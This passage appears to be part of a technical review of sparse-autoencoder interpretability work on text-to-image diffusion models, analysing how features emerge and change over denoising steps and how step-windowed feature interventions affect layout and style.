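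None of these designs guarantees that the network uses a feature for the same thing at every step.

### What the first step already contains

Tinaz and colleagues tested how early they could predict where objects would appear in the finished image. At each position of the grid, they took the strongest features and turned their labels into a word vector. To locate a church, for example, they marked every position whose vector was close enough to that of the word "church". They compared the marked area with the area that an automatic labelling system identified as a church in the finished image. They did this for the nouns in 5,000 prompts, leaving out those that Word2Vec did not contain or that the labelling system could not find in the image.

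At the first step, the predictions from the bottleneck block had an average intersection over union of about 0.26, although the network's estimate of the clean image still showed nothing recognisable. For one prompt, about men walking on dirt with palm trees behind them, the features already gave the approximate position of each object.

The score of 0.26 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a prediction that covered the whole picture would score 0.25 for an object that fills a quarter of it. Tinaz and colleagues could also extract a rough, less accurate layout from the pass without the prompt. At the first step, that pass receives only noise and an empty prompt, so the layout cannot have come from the prompt. The starting noise may already favour certain arrangements, which would make the prediction specific to the image. Or the method may benefit from common compositions, such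 as people standing near the middle. Comparing each prediction with the position of the same noun in other images would help distinguish these explanations.

Accuracy rose by the middle of the run and then levelled off. Tinaz and colleagues conclude that the layout is mostly final by then, but they add that the labelling system is sometimes less accurate than their late predictions, which would hide further improvement. The late predictions did become more specific. For one church, the mid-run prediction covered the whole building, while the last-step prediction left out the doors and windows, presumably because more specific features had taken over at those positions.

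The labels also become more coherent during denoising. Tinaz and colleagues measured a feature's cohesion by how close its words are to their average vector. Mean cohesion across all features rose from 0.588 at the first step to 0.639 in the middle and 0.664 at the end. The features also became more distinct from one another, as the average similarity between different features fell from 0.433 at the first step to 0.344 at the end.

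The labels behind these trends come from finished images. At the first step, a feature's active area matches the final objects less well, so its label is more likely to include unrelated words. This mismatch could lower cohesion even if the feature were just as specific as at later steps. Reconstruction gives some independent evidence that activity becomes more complex. In the block just after the bottleneck, twenty features explained 65% of the variance at the first step but only about 53% in the middle and at the end.

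### Why reading a feature is different from changing the image

Layout is easiest to read in the second half of denoising, but adding or subtracting object features at that stage no longer moves objects in Stable Diffusion v1.4. By then, the noisy latent already shows most of the scene. A "dog" feature may be active because the network has detected a dog in its input, and suppressing the feature does not remove the dog from the latent. The skip connections also carry information about the dog around the edited block.

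Tinaz and colleagues found features that respond across the whole picture at all three points in denoising that they studied, and in all three blocks of the model. They interpret these features as style, setting or mood. They found a cartoon feature at the first step, but turning it up there did not reliably produce a cartoon.

Reading a feature requires only its activation at one step, but an intervention's effect on the image depends on every factor in the earlier formula. A map of where and when a feature is active can therefore help in choosing where to intervene, but it is not enough to predict the result.

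### How quickly features change

Surkov and colleagues report that the active features stabilise quickly and then overlap strongly from step to step for most of the run. This seems to conflict with Lei and Yao, who report steady turnover. They compared the five features most representative of a concept at later steps with the corresponding five at the initial step. In down.2.1, the average overlap fell from 0.746 to 0.485 during the run. It also fell in the other three blocks, across 340 cases.

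The first result compares each step with the one before it, while the second compares each step with the start. Small changes between consecutive steps can add up. If each step were 99% similar to the previous one and the losses multiplied, the similarity between the first and last of 50 steps would be $0.99^{49}$, or about 0.61.

They also measure overlap differently. Surkov and colleagues use the cosine similarity between the full lists of feature strengths, so a small change in strength has a small effect. A top-five comparison counts only which features make the top five, so a small change in strength can replace one of them. For example, if six features have strengths 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5.9 and the last two values are swapped, the cosine similarity between the two lists is above 0.9999, but their top fives share only four features. The dictionaries also differ, and the timestep-dependent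 offsets in Lei and Yao's encoder could themselves change the ranking.

Raw activations, which involve no dictionary, show both patterns. In the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yeung and colleagues found a short early group of activations, covering roughly the first 10 to 15 of 50 steps, and then a much longer group whose activations differed mainly in scale. They also kept the activations from only some steps and replaced the rest with rescaled copies of the most recent one kept. The mean relative squared error was 0.048 when they kept every fifth step, 0.142 when they kept every tenth, and 0.414 when they kept every twenty-fifth.

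A feature that is active at one step will probably be active at the next, but its activity at the first step is a much weaker predictor of its activity at the last. Someone who selects features from early activations and then steers with them late relies on this weaker prediction.

### Activity moves between blocks

Lei and Yao's dictionary covers four blocks, so they can also compare a concept's activity between blocks. For most concepts, down.2.1 has the largest share of this activity throughout the run, but its share generally declines while those of mid.0 and up.0.1 grow. Similarly, for trains, benches, horses and airplanes, highly ranked features in down.2.1 are active early and then fade, while others in up.0.1 appear later and overtake them.

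Lei and Yao describe this as a redistribution of the concept towards later blocks. The shares alone do not establish that, because total activity also changes, and concept features in down.2.1 consistently weaken during the run. If one block's activity dropped from 8 units to 4 while another's stayed at 2, the second block's share would rise from 20% to 33% without its activity increasing. Some individual features in up.0.1 do grow stronger, which is better evidence, although the encoder's offsets could account for part of their rise.

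This order matches what Surkov and colleagues suggest about SDXL Turbo, where down.2.1 sets the overall composition and up.0.1 adds colour, texture and style. In a one-step model, this happens within a single pass through the network. In the 50-step SDXL runs, activity also shifts from down.2.1 to up.0.1 over the course of denoising. A test that covers only the late steps in down.2.1 could therefore miss a concept that is still active in up.0.1, and a null result would apply only to that block at those steps.

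### Separating new content from old

Much of what a block contains at one step was already there at the step before. If a dog appears early in the run, dog-related activity will probably persist to the end. An SAE trained on entire trajectories would have to represent this activity at every step, which would make it hard to tell when the dog first appeared. Yeung and colleagues designed the residualized temporal SAE (ReSAE) to separate new content from content carried forward.

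They record the update made by the bottleneck's cross-attention layer at six points in a 50-step run, using the pass with the prompt. At each of the 64 positions in the grid, this gives a trajectory of six activations, $a_0$ to $a_5$, with 1,280 numbers each. After standardising the activations, they fit a linear rule that predicts each one from the one before, with a separate rule for each position and transition. They keep the first activation and replace each later one with the part that the rule fails to predict:

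$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Suppose some content enters with size 1 at the third point and 90% of it survives each later transition. Its sizes in the original trajectory are 0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. If the linear rule predicts the decay exactly, the residuals are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0. One feature can then represent the arrival without also representing what follows from it.

The real activations are less tidy, but the linear rules still explain about two thirds of the variance at the last five points. Yeung and colleagues join the first activation and the five residuals into one vector of 7,680 numbers and train a single SAE on these vectors. It has 3,840 features, and on average 50 are active per trajectory. To recover a feature's direction $\phi_i$ at each point, they run the linear rule forwards and add the feature's own residual part $u_i$:

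$$\phi_i = W_i\,\phi_{i-1} + u_i$$

Each feature therefore has one strength for the whole run and a direction that can change over time. The encoder computes that strength from all six activations, so the strength is available only after the run ends. An experimenter could not use it partway through the run to decide whether a feature is present and how much of it to remove.

For each feature, Yeung and colleagues calculate a temporal profile of how much the feature adds at each of the five transitions beyond what the linear rule predicts. In 64% of ReSAE's features, at least three fifths of the squared profile falls on a single transition, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on the original trajectories. This comparison favours ReSAE because the profiles are calculated from the same residuals that ReSAE learned to reconstruct. When Yeung and colleagues instead used simple differences between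 neighbouring points, ReSAE's advantage was much smaller, at 59% to 37%.

ReSAE also has more features for late changes. The profiles of 21% of its features peak at one of the last two transitions, compared with 3% for the other SAE. ReSAE explains less of the variance in the original activations (47% versus 58%) but more of the variance in the residuals (31% versus 18%). The SAE that best reconstructs the original activations may therefore be a poor choice for finding out when something changed.

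### The prompt-switch test

To check whether ReSAE's features indicate when a change enters, Yeung and colleagues introduced changes at known times. They used 290 prompt pairs from RIEBench, a set of image edits by Surkov and colleagues. The two prompts in a pair differ in one respect, such as a cat in one and a tiger in the other. For each pair, the researchers generated an image from the first prompt, then four more from the same starting noise, each switching to the second prompt at a different step (9, 19, 29 or 39), for a total of 1,160 switched runs.

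They compared the feature strengths in each switched run with those in the unswitched one, averaged over the region of the edited object. They then picked the five features that differed most and added up their temporal profiles, weighting each by the size of its change. They estimated the switch time as the first transition at which this sum reached half its maximum.

The estimate was correct in 60% of runs. The SAE trained on the original trajectories was correct in 25%, no better than guessing among four times, because its features placed almost every switch at the first transition. As a control, Yeung and colleagues used the second prompt from the start, and ReSAE's features then pointed to the first transition in 260 of 290 cases.

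The 60% depends on how the features were chosen and combined. The prespecified analysis weighted five features by their contribution to a trained classifier and took the highest point of the combined profile. This gave 36% for ReSAE, against 25% for the other SAE. ReSAE still did better, but the 60% comes from a method that was not specified in advance.

Identifying the switch time does not require trajectory features. Yeung and colleagues trained classifiers to identify it from all the features at once. Classifiers reached 45% with ReSAE, 35% with a dictionary shared across steps, and 63% with separate SAEs for each point, trained on the same residuals. The separate SAEs have an advantage because each feature belongs to one point, so its identity reveals the time. Without any dictionary, a classifier using the difference in activations reached 60% after they removed information about the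 size of that difference. ReSAE does, though, let a researcher assign the change to features that can be followed through the run.

The late switches are another example of a change that can be detected from the network's features but has little effect on the image. The 90th percentile of the LPIPS distance in the edited region was 0.63 for switches at step 9 but only 0.04 for switches at step 39. The switch time could still be identified from the features more often than chance at all four steps. A strong feature response at step 39 could therefore mislead an experimenter into expecting a visible effect.

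Yeung and colleagues repeated the timing test on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates images from class labels rather than prompts. In 500 pairs of classes, they switched the label at one of three steps, so chance was one third. In the comparison they had specified in advance, a classifier using five ReSAE features identified the step in 62% of runs, against 54% for a timestep-conditioned SAE in the style of *TIDE*. With all features, the figures were 80% and 51%. But with the timestep-conditioned SAE, the size of the overall change was enough to identify the step in 90% of runs, and when they removed size from the five-feature comparison, the two dictionaries performed about equally. The result extends ReSAE's advantage to a second architecture, but it is weaker evidence that the identity of a few features reveals the timing.

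These results come from one layer in each model and one sampling schedule. Yeung and colleagues state that their method shows when and where a feature changes, but not what the feature means or what causal role it plays. Using five features, they could not identify even the kind of edit, such as a change of colour or object, at better than chance. They also steered images with the various dictionaries and compared the results at equal LPIPS distance from the original. Most differences between dictionary designs were within the margin of error, and better timing information did not clearly bring better control over the image.

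## Interventions at three stages of Stable Diffusion v1.4

To find out what a feature does at one point in a run, an experimenter has to change it only at that point. Tinaz and colleagues did this in Stable Diffusion v1.4 with object features and style features. They conclude that early interventions can control an image's composition, mid-run interventions can change its style but no longer its composition, and late interventions affect only minor details of texture.

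Each run had 50 deterministic steps. Tinaz and colleagues edited the update of the bottleneck block during the first 20 steps, the next 20 or the last 10, and made no edits during the other steps. They chose the bottleneck because earlier work on image editing had found interpretable directions there. Its grid has only 8 by 8 positions, so each covers about 1.6% of the picture.

For the early, middle and late stages, Tinaz and colleagues used SAE dictionaries trained on activations from the first, middle and last steps, respectively. By the end of the early stage, they were adding directions learned from activations 20 steps earlier. In an earlier workshop paper, they say that the first-step SAE generalises to nearby timesteps, but they give no measurements. Yeung and colleagues found an early group of similar activations at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lasts only 10 to 15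 steps, so the first-step dictionary may fit the end of the early stage less well.

### How they chose the features

For each feature, Tinaz and colleagues listed the objects whose outlines matched the area where the feature was active. To make these lists, they generated images from 40,000 prompts held out from SAE training and used existing vision models to name and outline the objects in the images.

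They preferred this to the common method of asking a language model to summarise the images in which a feature is strong. They object that language models make mistakes about spatial relations and counting, that the answer depends on the wording of the request, and that summarising many images costs too much.

The published description gives no minimum number of matches, so a single good overlap may be enough to add a name. This could matter because some features respond only at a fixed place in the grid, such as one corner or edge, whatever the picture shows. Such a feature could get the name "dog" from one image that happened to have a dog there. Tinaz and colleagues found these features at both the first and last steps, and suspect that the SAE uses them to reduce its reconstruction error.

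For each object, they changed all the features in that stage's dictionary whose word lists contained the object's name. Because a style has no outline, they chose style features using the word lists and a visual check of the images in which each feature was strongest. They picked three features from the mid-run dictionary, one each for cartoons, beaches with sea and sand, and paintings, and then found the early and late counterparts by matching labels.

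This gave the middle stage an advantage from the start. A person had inspected the middle-stage features and judged that they represented a style, while the early and late features were chosen only for having similar words on their lists.

### Confining an object to one quadrant

The layout test was to make an object appear in only one quadrant of the image. With the prompt "An apple in a basket", for example, the apples had to appear at the bottom right. The prompt already mentions an apple, so the features only have to determine where it goes.

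Let $a_p$ be the block's update at grid position $p$, $z_p$ the list of feature strengths there, $C$ the set of features for the object, and $S$ the 16 positions in the chosen quadrant. The edit is

$$a'_p = \begin{cases} a_p + \beta\,\lVert z_p\rVert \displaystyle\sum_{i\in C} f_i & \text{if } p \in S\\[2ex] a_p - \displaystyle\sum_{i\in C} f_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Inside the quadrant, the edit adds the directions of all the object's features, scaled by $\lVert z_p\rVert$, the norm of the SAE code at that position. Outside the quadrant, it subtracts each direction once.

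The subtraction lowers the features' strengths rather than setting them to zero. Suppose an apple feature has strength 12 at one position outside the quadrant and 0 at its neighbour. The formula removes one unit at both, leaving 11 at the first position and −1 at the neighbour. Setting the feature to zero would remove 12 units at the first position and nothing at the neighbour.

The subtraction is also tiny compared with the addition. In the early stage $\beta$ was 4000, so wherever the code has a size of at least 1, the addition inside the quadrant is at least 4,000 times as large as the subtraction outside it. If the experiments followed the printed formula, they tested almost exclusively the effect of adding an object's features in one place and provide little evidence about removing them everywhere else.

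In the example images, early edits moved a bee, a book and a dog to the chosen quadrants, while other things, such as a flower, stayed in the picture. In a larger test, Tinaz and colleagues tried to place each of ten common objects in each of the four quadrants. They located the object in the finished image with CLIPSeg, a model that scores how well each pixel matches a word. An edit succeeded if the centre of mass of those scores fell in the intended quadrant.

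| Stage | Steps | Strength $\beta$ | Strength × steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 4000 | 80,000 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 0.35 |
| Late | 10 | 1000 | 10,000 | 0.23 |
| Chance | | | | 0.25 |

An edit that did nothing would score about 0.25, because the object would stay where it was and match one of its four targets. The early score is far above that. It shows only that the centre of mass was in the right quadrant, so the object may also have been present in the other three. Tinaz and colleagues also don't report what a random direction of the same size would do. Early control over the position of objects is still the best supported of the layout results, because the features were chosen by name and the success rate was 80%.

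Tinaz and colleagues regard the middle score of 0.35 as comparable to chance, but that depends on the number of images, which they do not give. If they used one image for each pairing of object and quadrant, the score would mean 14 successes out of 40 where chance predicts 10, and the difference could easily be luck. But luck could not plausibly explain the same score with a hundred images per pairing, which would mean 1,400 successes out of 4,000 where chance predicts 1,000.

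The score would also miss an effect in one of their mid-run examples. They added the book features in the top-left quadrant of a scene that was mostly one large book, with a tea cup in that quadrant. The large book stayed in place, but the tea cup turned into a book, so the features could evidently still create an object at this stage. Because the large book still dominated the picture, the centre of mass would hardly move, and the edit would probably count as a failure.

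### Unequal strengths

The early and middle stages lasted equally long, but the middle stage received only a tenth of the nominal strength. The middle-stage intervention may therefore have failed to move objects because it was weaker. The usual way to rule this out is to compare the stages at equal doses, but the published figures do not allow that for these two stages.

The middle and late stages make a fairer comparison. The total nominal strength across all steps was higher in the late stage (10,000 against 8,000), yet the success rate was lower. This suggests that timing itself matters, at least in the second half of the run.

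These nominal figures are only a rough guide, because the actual push also depends on the size of the SAE code, which can differ between dictionaries and steps, and on how many features have the object's name on their lists. If the early dictionary had twenty features for "dog" and the middle one had five, the same $\beta$ would give quite different pushes. Tinaz and colleagues report neither the code sizes nor the feature counts.

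The choice of 400 has some justification. Even at that strength, the mid-run edits visibly distorted the images without changing the layout, and edits ten times as strong might have ruined them. But Tinaz and colleagues report only one strength per stage for layout edits, so their results don't show whether an intermediate value would have moved the object.

The accuracy of layout predictions levels off by the middle of the run, which separately supports the conclusion that composition is final by then. The interventions show only that, at this strength, intervening on the bottleneck from step 20 to step 40 seldom moves an object already in the scene.

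### Changing the style

For style, Tinaz and colleagues added a single feature over the whole grid:

$$a'_p = a_p + \beta\,\frac{\lVert z_p\rVert}{\sum_q \lVert z_q\rVert}\,f_i$$

The fractions add up to 1, so $\beta$ is the total strength over all 64 positions. With $\beta=10$, the average position receives about 0.16 units of the feature. The strengths for style and layout are therefore on different scales, and the two kinds of edit differ in strength by much more than the gap between 10 and 4000.

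The three style features and their counterparts were tested on 1,000 prompts, and any rise in CLIP similarity to the feature's words counted as a success.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength $\beta$ | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Steps | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Success, cartoon | 77% | 94% | 85% |
| Success, beach | 58% | 96% | 73% |
| Success, painting | 73% | 88% | 76% |
| Success, average | 69% | 93% | 78% |
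| CLIP gain, average | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| LPIPS, average | 0.653 | 0.385 | 0.114 |

(These are the figures in the paper's own table. A sentence next to it gives 78% for the early stage and 69% for the late one, but the results for the individual features show that the sentence has them the wrong way round.)

Interventions in the middle stage produce the largest CLIP gain for every feature. The smallest of these gains is 0.015, for paintings, while the largest gain in the other two stages is 0.010, for the cartoon feature in the early stage.

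The success rates are harder to interpret. Tinaz and colleagues describe late edits as ineffective at changing style, yet 78% of these edits met their own criterion for success. That criterion counts any increase in similarity as a success, so slight changes of texture can produce a high success rate even if none of the images look like a cartoon.

The late stage has a higher success rate than the early one, despite a similar average gain, because late edits barely change the image, so even a small average gain means the similarity rises for most images. Early edits change the whole image and can raise or lower the similarity a lot. If the gains are normally distributed, the early stage's 69% success rate and average gain of 0.007 imply a standard deviation of about 0.014, compared with only about 0.008 for the late stage.

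A rise in CLIP similarity does not necessarily mean a change of style. The target is an average of the words on a feature's list, and most of those words name things in the image. An edit can therefore raise the score either by adding sand to a scene or by making the scene look painted.

The target also differs between stages, because each dictionary has its own word lists. Before any edit, the images had average similarities of 0.194, 0.192 and 0.190 to the early, middle and late beach targets. If the starting images were the same in all three tests, these differences come from the words alone. They are nearly as large as the 0.003 gain from the early beach edit.

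Tinaz and colleagues can answer the objection about strength much better for style than for layout. They varied the strength of the cartoon feature widely at each stage. In the early stage, different strengths gave different compositions but never a consistent cartoon look. In the middle stage, the images became more cartoonish as the strength increased. In the late stage, even high strengths produced only minor texture changes. They also report in the workshop paper that they chose the early strength of 8 by grid search, so they did not carry over a value that suited another stage.

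The late stage's smaller CLIP gain could also be due to its having fewer steps, which gave it half the dose of the middle stage. If the gain were proportional to the dose, halving the middle stage's dose would reduce its gain from 0.021 to roughly 0.010, still well above the late stage's 0.006. Proportionality is a crude assumption, but this estimate and the range of strengths tested make it unlikely that the number of steps explains the whole difference.

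These results support the claim that this kind of style edit works best in the middle of the run. The claim that such edits also preserve the composition relies on visual comparison, because an average LPIPS of 0.385 indicates a substantial change but not what kind of change it is.

### Different features under one name

The early, middle and late "beach" features in the table are three directions from three dictionaries, connected only by the similarity of their word lists, so their results should not be read as three effects of one feature. When the early beach feature fails to produce a beach, the early steps may be unsuited to the edit, or the word match may have picked the wrong feature.

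In the workshop paper, Tinaz and colleagues chose four features directly from the first-step dictionary because the images in which they were strongest seemed to share a style. The features covered comic-book covers and posters, computer screens, books, and game art. Turning them up in the early stage did not produce those styles either. Instead, images generated with the same feature turned up had similar patterns of lines, edge directions and brightness gradients.

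A poor match between dictionaries therefore can't be the only reason early style edits fail. The result also suggests that early features have a consistent effect that their labels don't describe. The labels describe what appears at the end of the run in places where the feature was active at the beginning. The feature labeled "books" may respond to something book-like objects share, such as straight parallel edges, and adding it could then produce straight edges in any scene. Tinaz and colleagues similarly suggest that early features are closer to low-level image properties than to high-level meaning.

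Early interventions can affect more than composition. The same edit can move objects and leave a consistent pattern of lines and edges, which a researcher who looked only at the layout would miss.

The two versions of the work also use different cartoon features in the middle of the run, number 1314 in the workshop paper and number 1722 in the conference paper. The beach and painting features have the same numbers in both papers. The two cartoon features are most likely separate entries in the same dictionary that both gave images a cartoon look. If so, testing either one alone doesn't cover everything the network represents as cartoon-like.

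This experiment compares procedures that each have their own dictionary, features and strength. The procedure for placing objects works at the start of the run and the one for changing style works in the middle, but the difference could come from the steps, the features or both. To separate the effect of timing from the effect of switching features, an experimenter would have to add the same direction at every stage.

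### Leakage around the bottleneck

Tinaz and colleagues needed a very high intervention strength of 4000 to place objects reliably, even in the early stage. They suggest that information bypasses their edit through the U-Net's skip connections and the pass without the prompt.

The skip connections carry information around the bottleneck. At each step, the shrinking half sends copies of its activations through them before the edit happens. If the latent already shows a dog on the left, the expanding half receives the dog's position through these copies, whatever the experimenter adds on the right of the bottleneck's grid. But the edit changes the latent slightly, which changes the copies at the next step, and over many steps these changes may add up until the image matches the edit.

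Leakage makes the bottleneck's $J_k$ smaller than it would be if all information had to pass through that block, and probably also makes $J_k$ depend more on the step. Near the start, the latent is almost pure noise, so the copies contain little about where objects are. By the middle of denoising, they contain most of the scene. The bottleneck could therefore lose its control over layout before the layout is final.

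This possibility further weakens the middle-stage result. If the edit needed a strength of 4000 to overcome leakage when the copies contained little, it would probably need at least as much once they showed the scene clearly. Tinaz and colleagues used 400. Changes in the size of the SAE code could make up some of the difference, but a failure at 400 may only mean that the edit was too weak to overcome the skip connections.

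Editing a block in the shrinking half could check this, because the edit would also enter the skip connections that branch off after that block. Tinaz and colleagues trained dictionaries for one block on each side of the bottleneck but report interventions only at the bottleneck.

Their other proposed route around the edit, the pass without the prompt, is less convincing. If the edit affects only the prompted pass, as their explanation implies, guidance amplifies it by a factor of 7.5, so leaving the unprompted pass unedited should make the edit stronger within a single step. The unprompted pass could still work against the edit at later steps, because it reads the shared latent and makes its own prediction of what the scene contains.

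Leakage might also account for the weak effect of late edits. In the prompt-switch experiments of Yeung and colleagues, the new prompt reached all the cross-attention layers, not only the one at the bottleneck, but a switch at step 39 of 50 still changed the edited region far less than a switch at step 9. The late stage thus seems to have little influence on the image even when the change enters the network in many places. However, a later switch also leaves fewer steps for the new prompt to act, so these experiments have the same problem of unequal doses.

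### Other models and replications

Tinaz and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly. They argue that what a diffusion model learns depends mainly on the denoising task and less on the architecture. A diffusion model resembles a series of denoising autoencoders, one for each noise level. Such autoencoders learn useful representations by restoring corrupted inputs, so a transformer trained on the same task should develop similar concepts. The researchers also expect diffusion transformers to avoid the leakage problem, because these models lack a U-Net's skip connections.

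The argument is reasonable for the general order of events. It fits the theory, in which the order depends on the data and the noise schedule, and coarse structure usually comes before fine detail. But the argument gives no reason to expect the same boundaries between stages. Even within Stable Diffusion v1.4, the boundaries were a choice, since the workshop paper ended the middle window at $t=0.3$ and the conference paper extended it to 0.2. With only three windows, the experiment also can't show when in the first 20 steps control over layout is lost.

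Evidence from transformers is so far indirect. Huang and colleagues report that diffusion transformers learn a hierarchy from three-dimensional structure through object classes to fine-grained concepts. Yeung and colleagues could tell from a transformer's features when they had switched the class label. Neither result shows whether adding an object feature early in denoising moves the object, or whether adding a style feature midway through changes the style.

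Later work on U-Nets has not filled the gap either. Yeung and colleagues study the same layer in a closely related model, but their experiments are about when a change enters, and they compare steering across kinds of dictionary. Lei and Yao cite the three-stage work as an example of separate dictionaries, but build a shared one for a different model. *CASL* (2026) also trains an SAE on bottleneck activations, but takes them from one fixed timestep, so it has no separate early, middle and late dictionaries to compare.

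So far, the three-stage results come from one research group, one model and one block. Tinaz and colleagues have published their code, which should make it easier for others to repeat the middle-stage layout edits at several strengths between 400 and 4000.

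## Moving one fixed feature across step windows

Surkov and colleagues kept a feature's direction fixed and changed only the steps at which they added it. They took features from the dictionaries they had trained on one-step runs of SDXL Turbo and added them to 25-step runs of SDXL. These tests avoid the main problem with the three-stage experiment on Stable Diffusion v1.4, where the feature changed along with the stage.

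### Sliding windows in SDXL

Surkov and colleagues used two sets of step windows. In one set, the intervention started at step 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 and continued to the end of the run. In the other, it started at the same steps but lasted only five steps. These shorter windows split the early and middle stages in half, and the last one, steps 20 to 25, covers the whole late stage.

Steering from beginning to end changed the images a great deal, and starting later preserved more of the original. This alone is only weak evidence about the effect of timing, because starting later also means steering for fewer steps. At constant strength, steering from step 20 to step 25 applies only a fifth as much total steering as steering from step 0 to step 25.

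The five-step windows are a better test because they all have the same length. For these windows, Surkov and colleagues report that features from different blocks can be effective over different ranges of steps, and that features in up.0.1 start working later than features in down.2.1.

Comparing the two sets could also show whether the effects of different windows add together. If the linear formula holds, the effect of steering over steps 0 to 25 minus the effect of steering over steps 5 to 25 should match the effect of steering over steps 0 to 5. A mismatch would mean that the windows interact. For example, later steps might undo steering that stops early but not steering that continues. This check requires measuring each change, but Surkov and colleagues published pictures without scores.

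### The tiger texture

One of the seven features in these pictures is "tiger texture", from up.0.1. Surkov and colleagues added it over a pirate's whole face and over all of a cat except its ears.

Choosing the area this way works only if the face stays where it is. If a push in the first five steps moves or reshapes the face, the area no longer matches it, and the texture may end up in the wrong place. A poor result in the earliest window could therefore come from the mismatched area rather than from the feature. Features added over the whole grid, such as "cartoon" and "evil", do not have this problem.

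The tiger feature is also the one that needed different treatment in the two guidance passes. Adding it to both would presumably have made it appear to have no effect in any window, so Surkov and colleagues add features to the prompted pass and subtract them from the unprompted one.

This solution complicates comparisons between steps. Suppose that adding the feature shifts the prediction by $\delta_c$ in the prompted pass, and that subtracting it shifts the prediction by $-\delta_u$ in the other. The guided prediction then moves by

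$$w\,\delta_c + (w-1)\,\delta_u$$

At a guidance scale of 7.5, this is $7.5\,\delta_c + 6.5\,\delta_u$, so nearly half of the push can come from the unprompted pass. The two passes may respond differently as the image takes shape. If so, a feature's apparent timing would depend partly on how the network processes an empty prompt. Repeating the window tests with the prompted pass alone would check this.

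### What "start working" means

A viewer comparing a set of pictures will judge that a feature starts working in the first window where its effect is visible. Which window that is depends on the strength of the intervention. Suppose a feature's effects in the five windows are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 1, and the viewer notices anything above 1.5. The viewer first sees the effect in the second window. At double the strength, the effects become 2, 4, 8, 6 and 2, and the viewer sees it in the first window.

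The strengths also vary between images. For a feature that changes ears, Surkov and colleagues used a strength of 5 on the pirate image and 3 on the cat image. If the features from up.0.1 were weaker overall than those from down.2.1, they could seem to take effect later even if both had the same pattern over time. Scores at several strengths would distinguish a later peak from a weaker effect.

The pictures cover only seven features and a few prompts, with no random direction of the same size for comparison. They also come from the group's first working dictionaries, in which 10 features are active at each position, while the best ones use 160. The observation about the two blocks is plausible, but it is based on examples and has not yet been measured.

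A fixed direction might also fit the network less well at some steps than at others. Yeung and colleagues provide rough evidence on this from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They steered at every step and compared a dictionary trained only on the first timestep with separate dictionaries for each sampled timestep. At the second of their two distortion levels, the reused dictionary had a steering score of 0.251. The separate dictionaries scored 0.365 and 0.387 with 10 active features per timestep, and 0.279 and 0.255 with 50. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely, so it is unclear whether reusing a dictionary lowers the steering score.

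### How much of the timing belongs to the block

The features that start to have an effect later come from a different block, and the blocks differ even when timing isn't a factor. Surkov and colleagues compared the blocks in SDXL Turbo by strengthening features wherever they were active, without limiting the intervention to part of the run.

| Measure in SDXL Turbo | down.2.1 | up.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
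| Pixel change inside the active area | 128.9 | 98.9 |
| Pixel change outside the active area | 105.6 | 34.7 |
| CLIP similarity to "texture", feature alone with an empty prompt | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Colour variation within active areas | 86.2 | 73.8 |

(The pixel changes are for a modulation strength of 10, on a scale with a maximum of 765. The caption of the original table gives the inside and outside values in the opposite order, but the accompanying text only makes sense with the order used here.)

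Features in down.2.1 change the picture almost as much outside the area where they are active as inside it. Features in up.0.1 have a much more local effect and are more closely connected to texture and colour. For comparison, photographs of real textures have a similarity of 0.18 to the word "texture".

These differences resemble the difference between early and mid-run interventions, as Surkov and colleagues point out. Earlier work on ordinary diffusion models found that layout forms first, then content, and finally material and style, which is similar to the order they see across the layers of SDXL Turbo.

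A researcher who tests a composition feature in down.2.1 and a texture feature in up.0.1 could therefore mistake a difference between blocks for a difference between steps. They could also make the opposite mistake, because activity shifts from down.2.1 to up.0.1 during the run.

Tinaz and colleagues made all their edits at the bottleneck, but Surkov and colleagues found that most interventions on the corresponding block of SDXL Turbo had very subtle effects. This also makes the papers harder to compare. The useful window for style at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion v1.4 may differ from the useful window for texture in up.0.1 of SDXL.

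In the linear formula, only $J_k$ depends directly on the block, but $\Phi$ affects coarse and fine changes differently. If an up.0.1 feature produces fine texture, later steps may remove most of the change made by an early intervention, while a broad change from down.2.1 survives. The up.0.1 feature would then start working later because its changes are fine, even if the block responded equally strongly at every step.

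### Separating block from time

An experiment that separates the two has to test every block in every window. Two blocks and two windows are enough to show the logic, with invented effect sizes:

| | Early window | Late window |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 8 | 2 |
| Block B, with the same timing | 4 | 1 |
| Block B, with different timing | 1 | 4 |

In the case where both blocks have the same timing, block B has half the effect of block A in both windows, and the early window is four times as effective in either block. In the case where their timing differs, the better window depends on the block, so a statement such as "this concept works early" is incomplete unless it names the block.

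The concept also has to stay the same, because comparing a cartoon feature in one block with a tiger feature in another would mix the effect of the block with the effect of the content. The experimenter would need a cartoon feature in each block and could set the strengths so that steering for the whole run changes the image by the same amount in both. Using those strengths in every window would then show how each block's effect is distributed across the denoising steps. Adding a random vector of equal size in the same block and window would show how much of the change any vector of that size would cause.

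Existing dictionaries cover parts of this design. SAeUron, a method for removing concepts from generated images, pools the activations of one block across all steps, as Lei and Yao note. With Lei and Yao's shared dictionary, an experimenter could add the same entry at any block and step. The same direction may still mean different things in two blocks, because different layers process it afterwards, so a careful test would also include the best feature for the concept in each block.

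Surkov and colleagues also have a benchmark, RIEBench, that transfers features from one image to another and scores the result with LPIPS and CLIP similarity. By their count of the selected features, up.0.1 was the most important block for changes of colour, material, background and style, and up.0.0 was the most important for other edits. However, they average each feature's activity over the steps before selecting it, so the counts do not show when a block matters. Running RIEBench on the sliding windows would supply the missing scores for each window.

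An experimenter could also record how much the noise prediction changes at the step of the intervention. For each block, this measures $J_k$ times the added direction, without the influence of later steps. It would show whether early pushes in up.0.1 fail because the prediction hardly responds or because later steps remove the change.

### Steering only where a feature is active

Another way to choose the steps is to steer only at those where the feature is normally active. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, compared this with steering at all timesteps. They wanted to create images that activate a feature as strongly as possible. They first steered the model to produce a rough image, then optimised that image to increase the feature's activation.

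They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on images in many artistic styles, and intervened at one attention layer in the expanding half of the U-Net. They took the SAE from SAeUron, so its directions are the same at every timestep. For comparison, they steered single channels of the same layer without an SAE.

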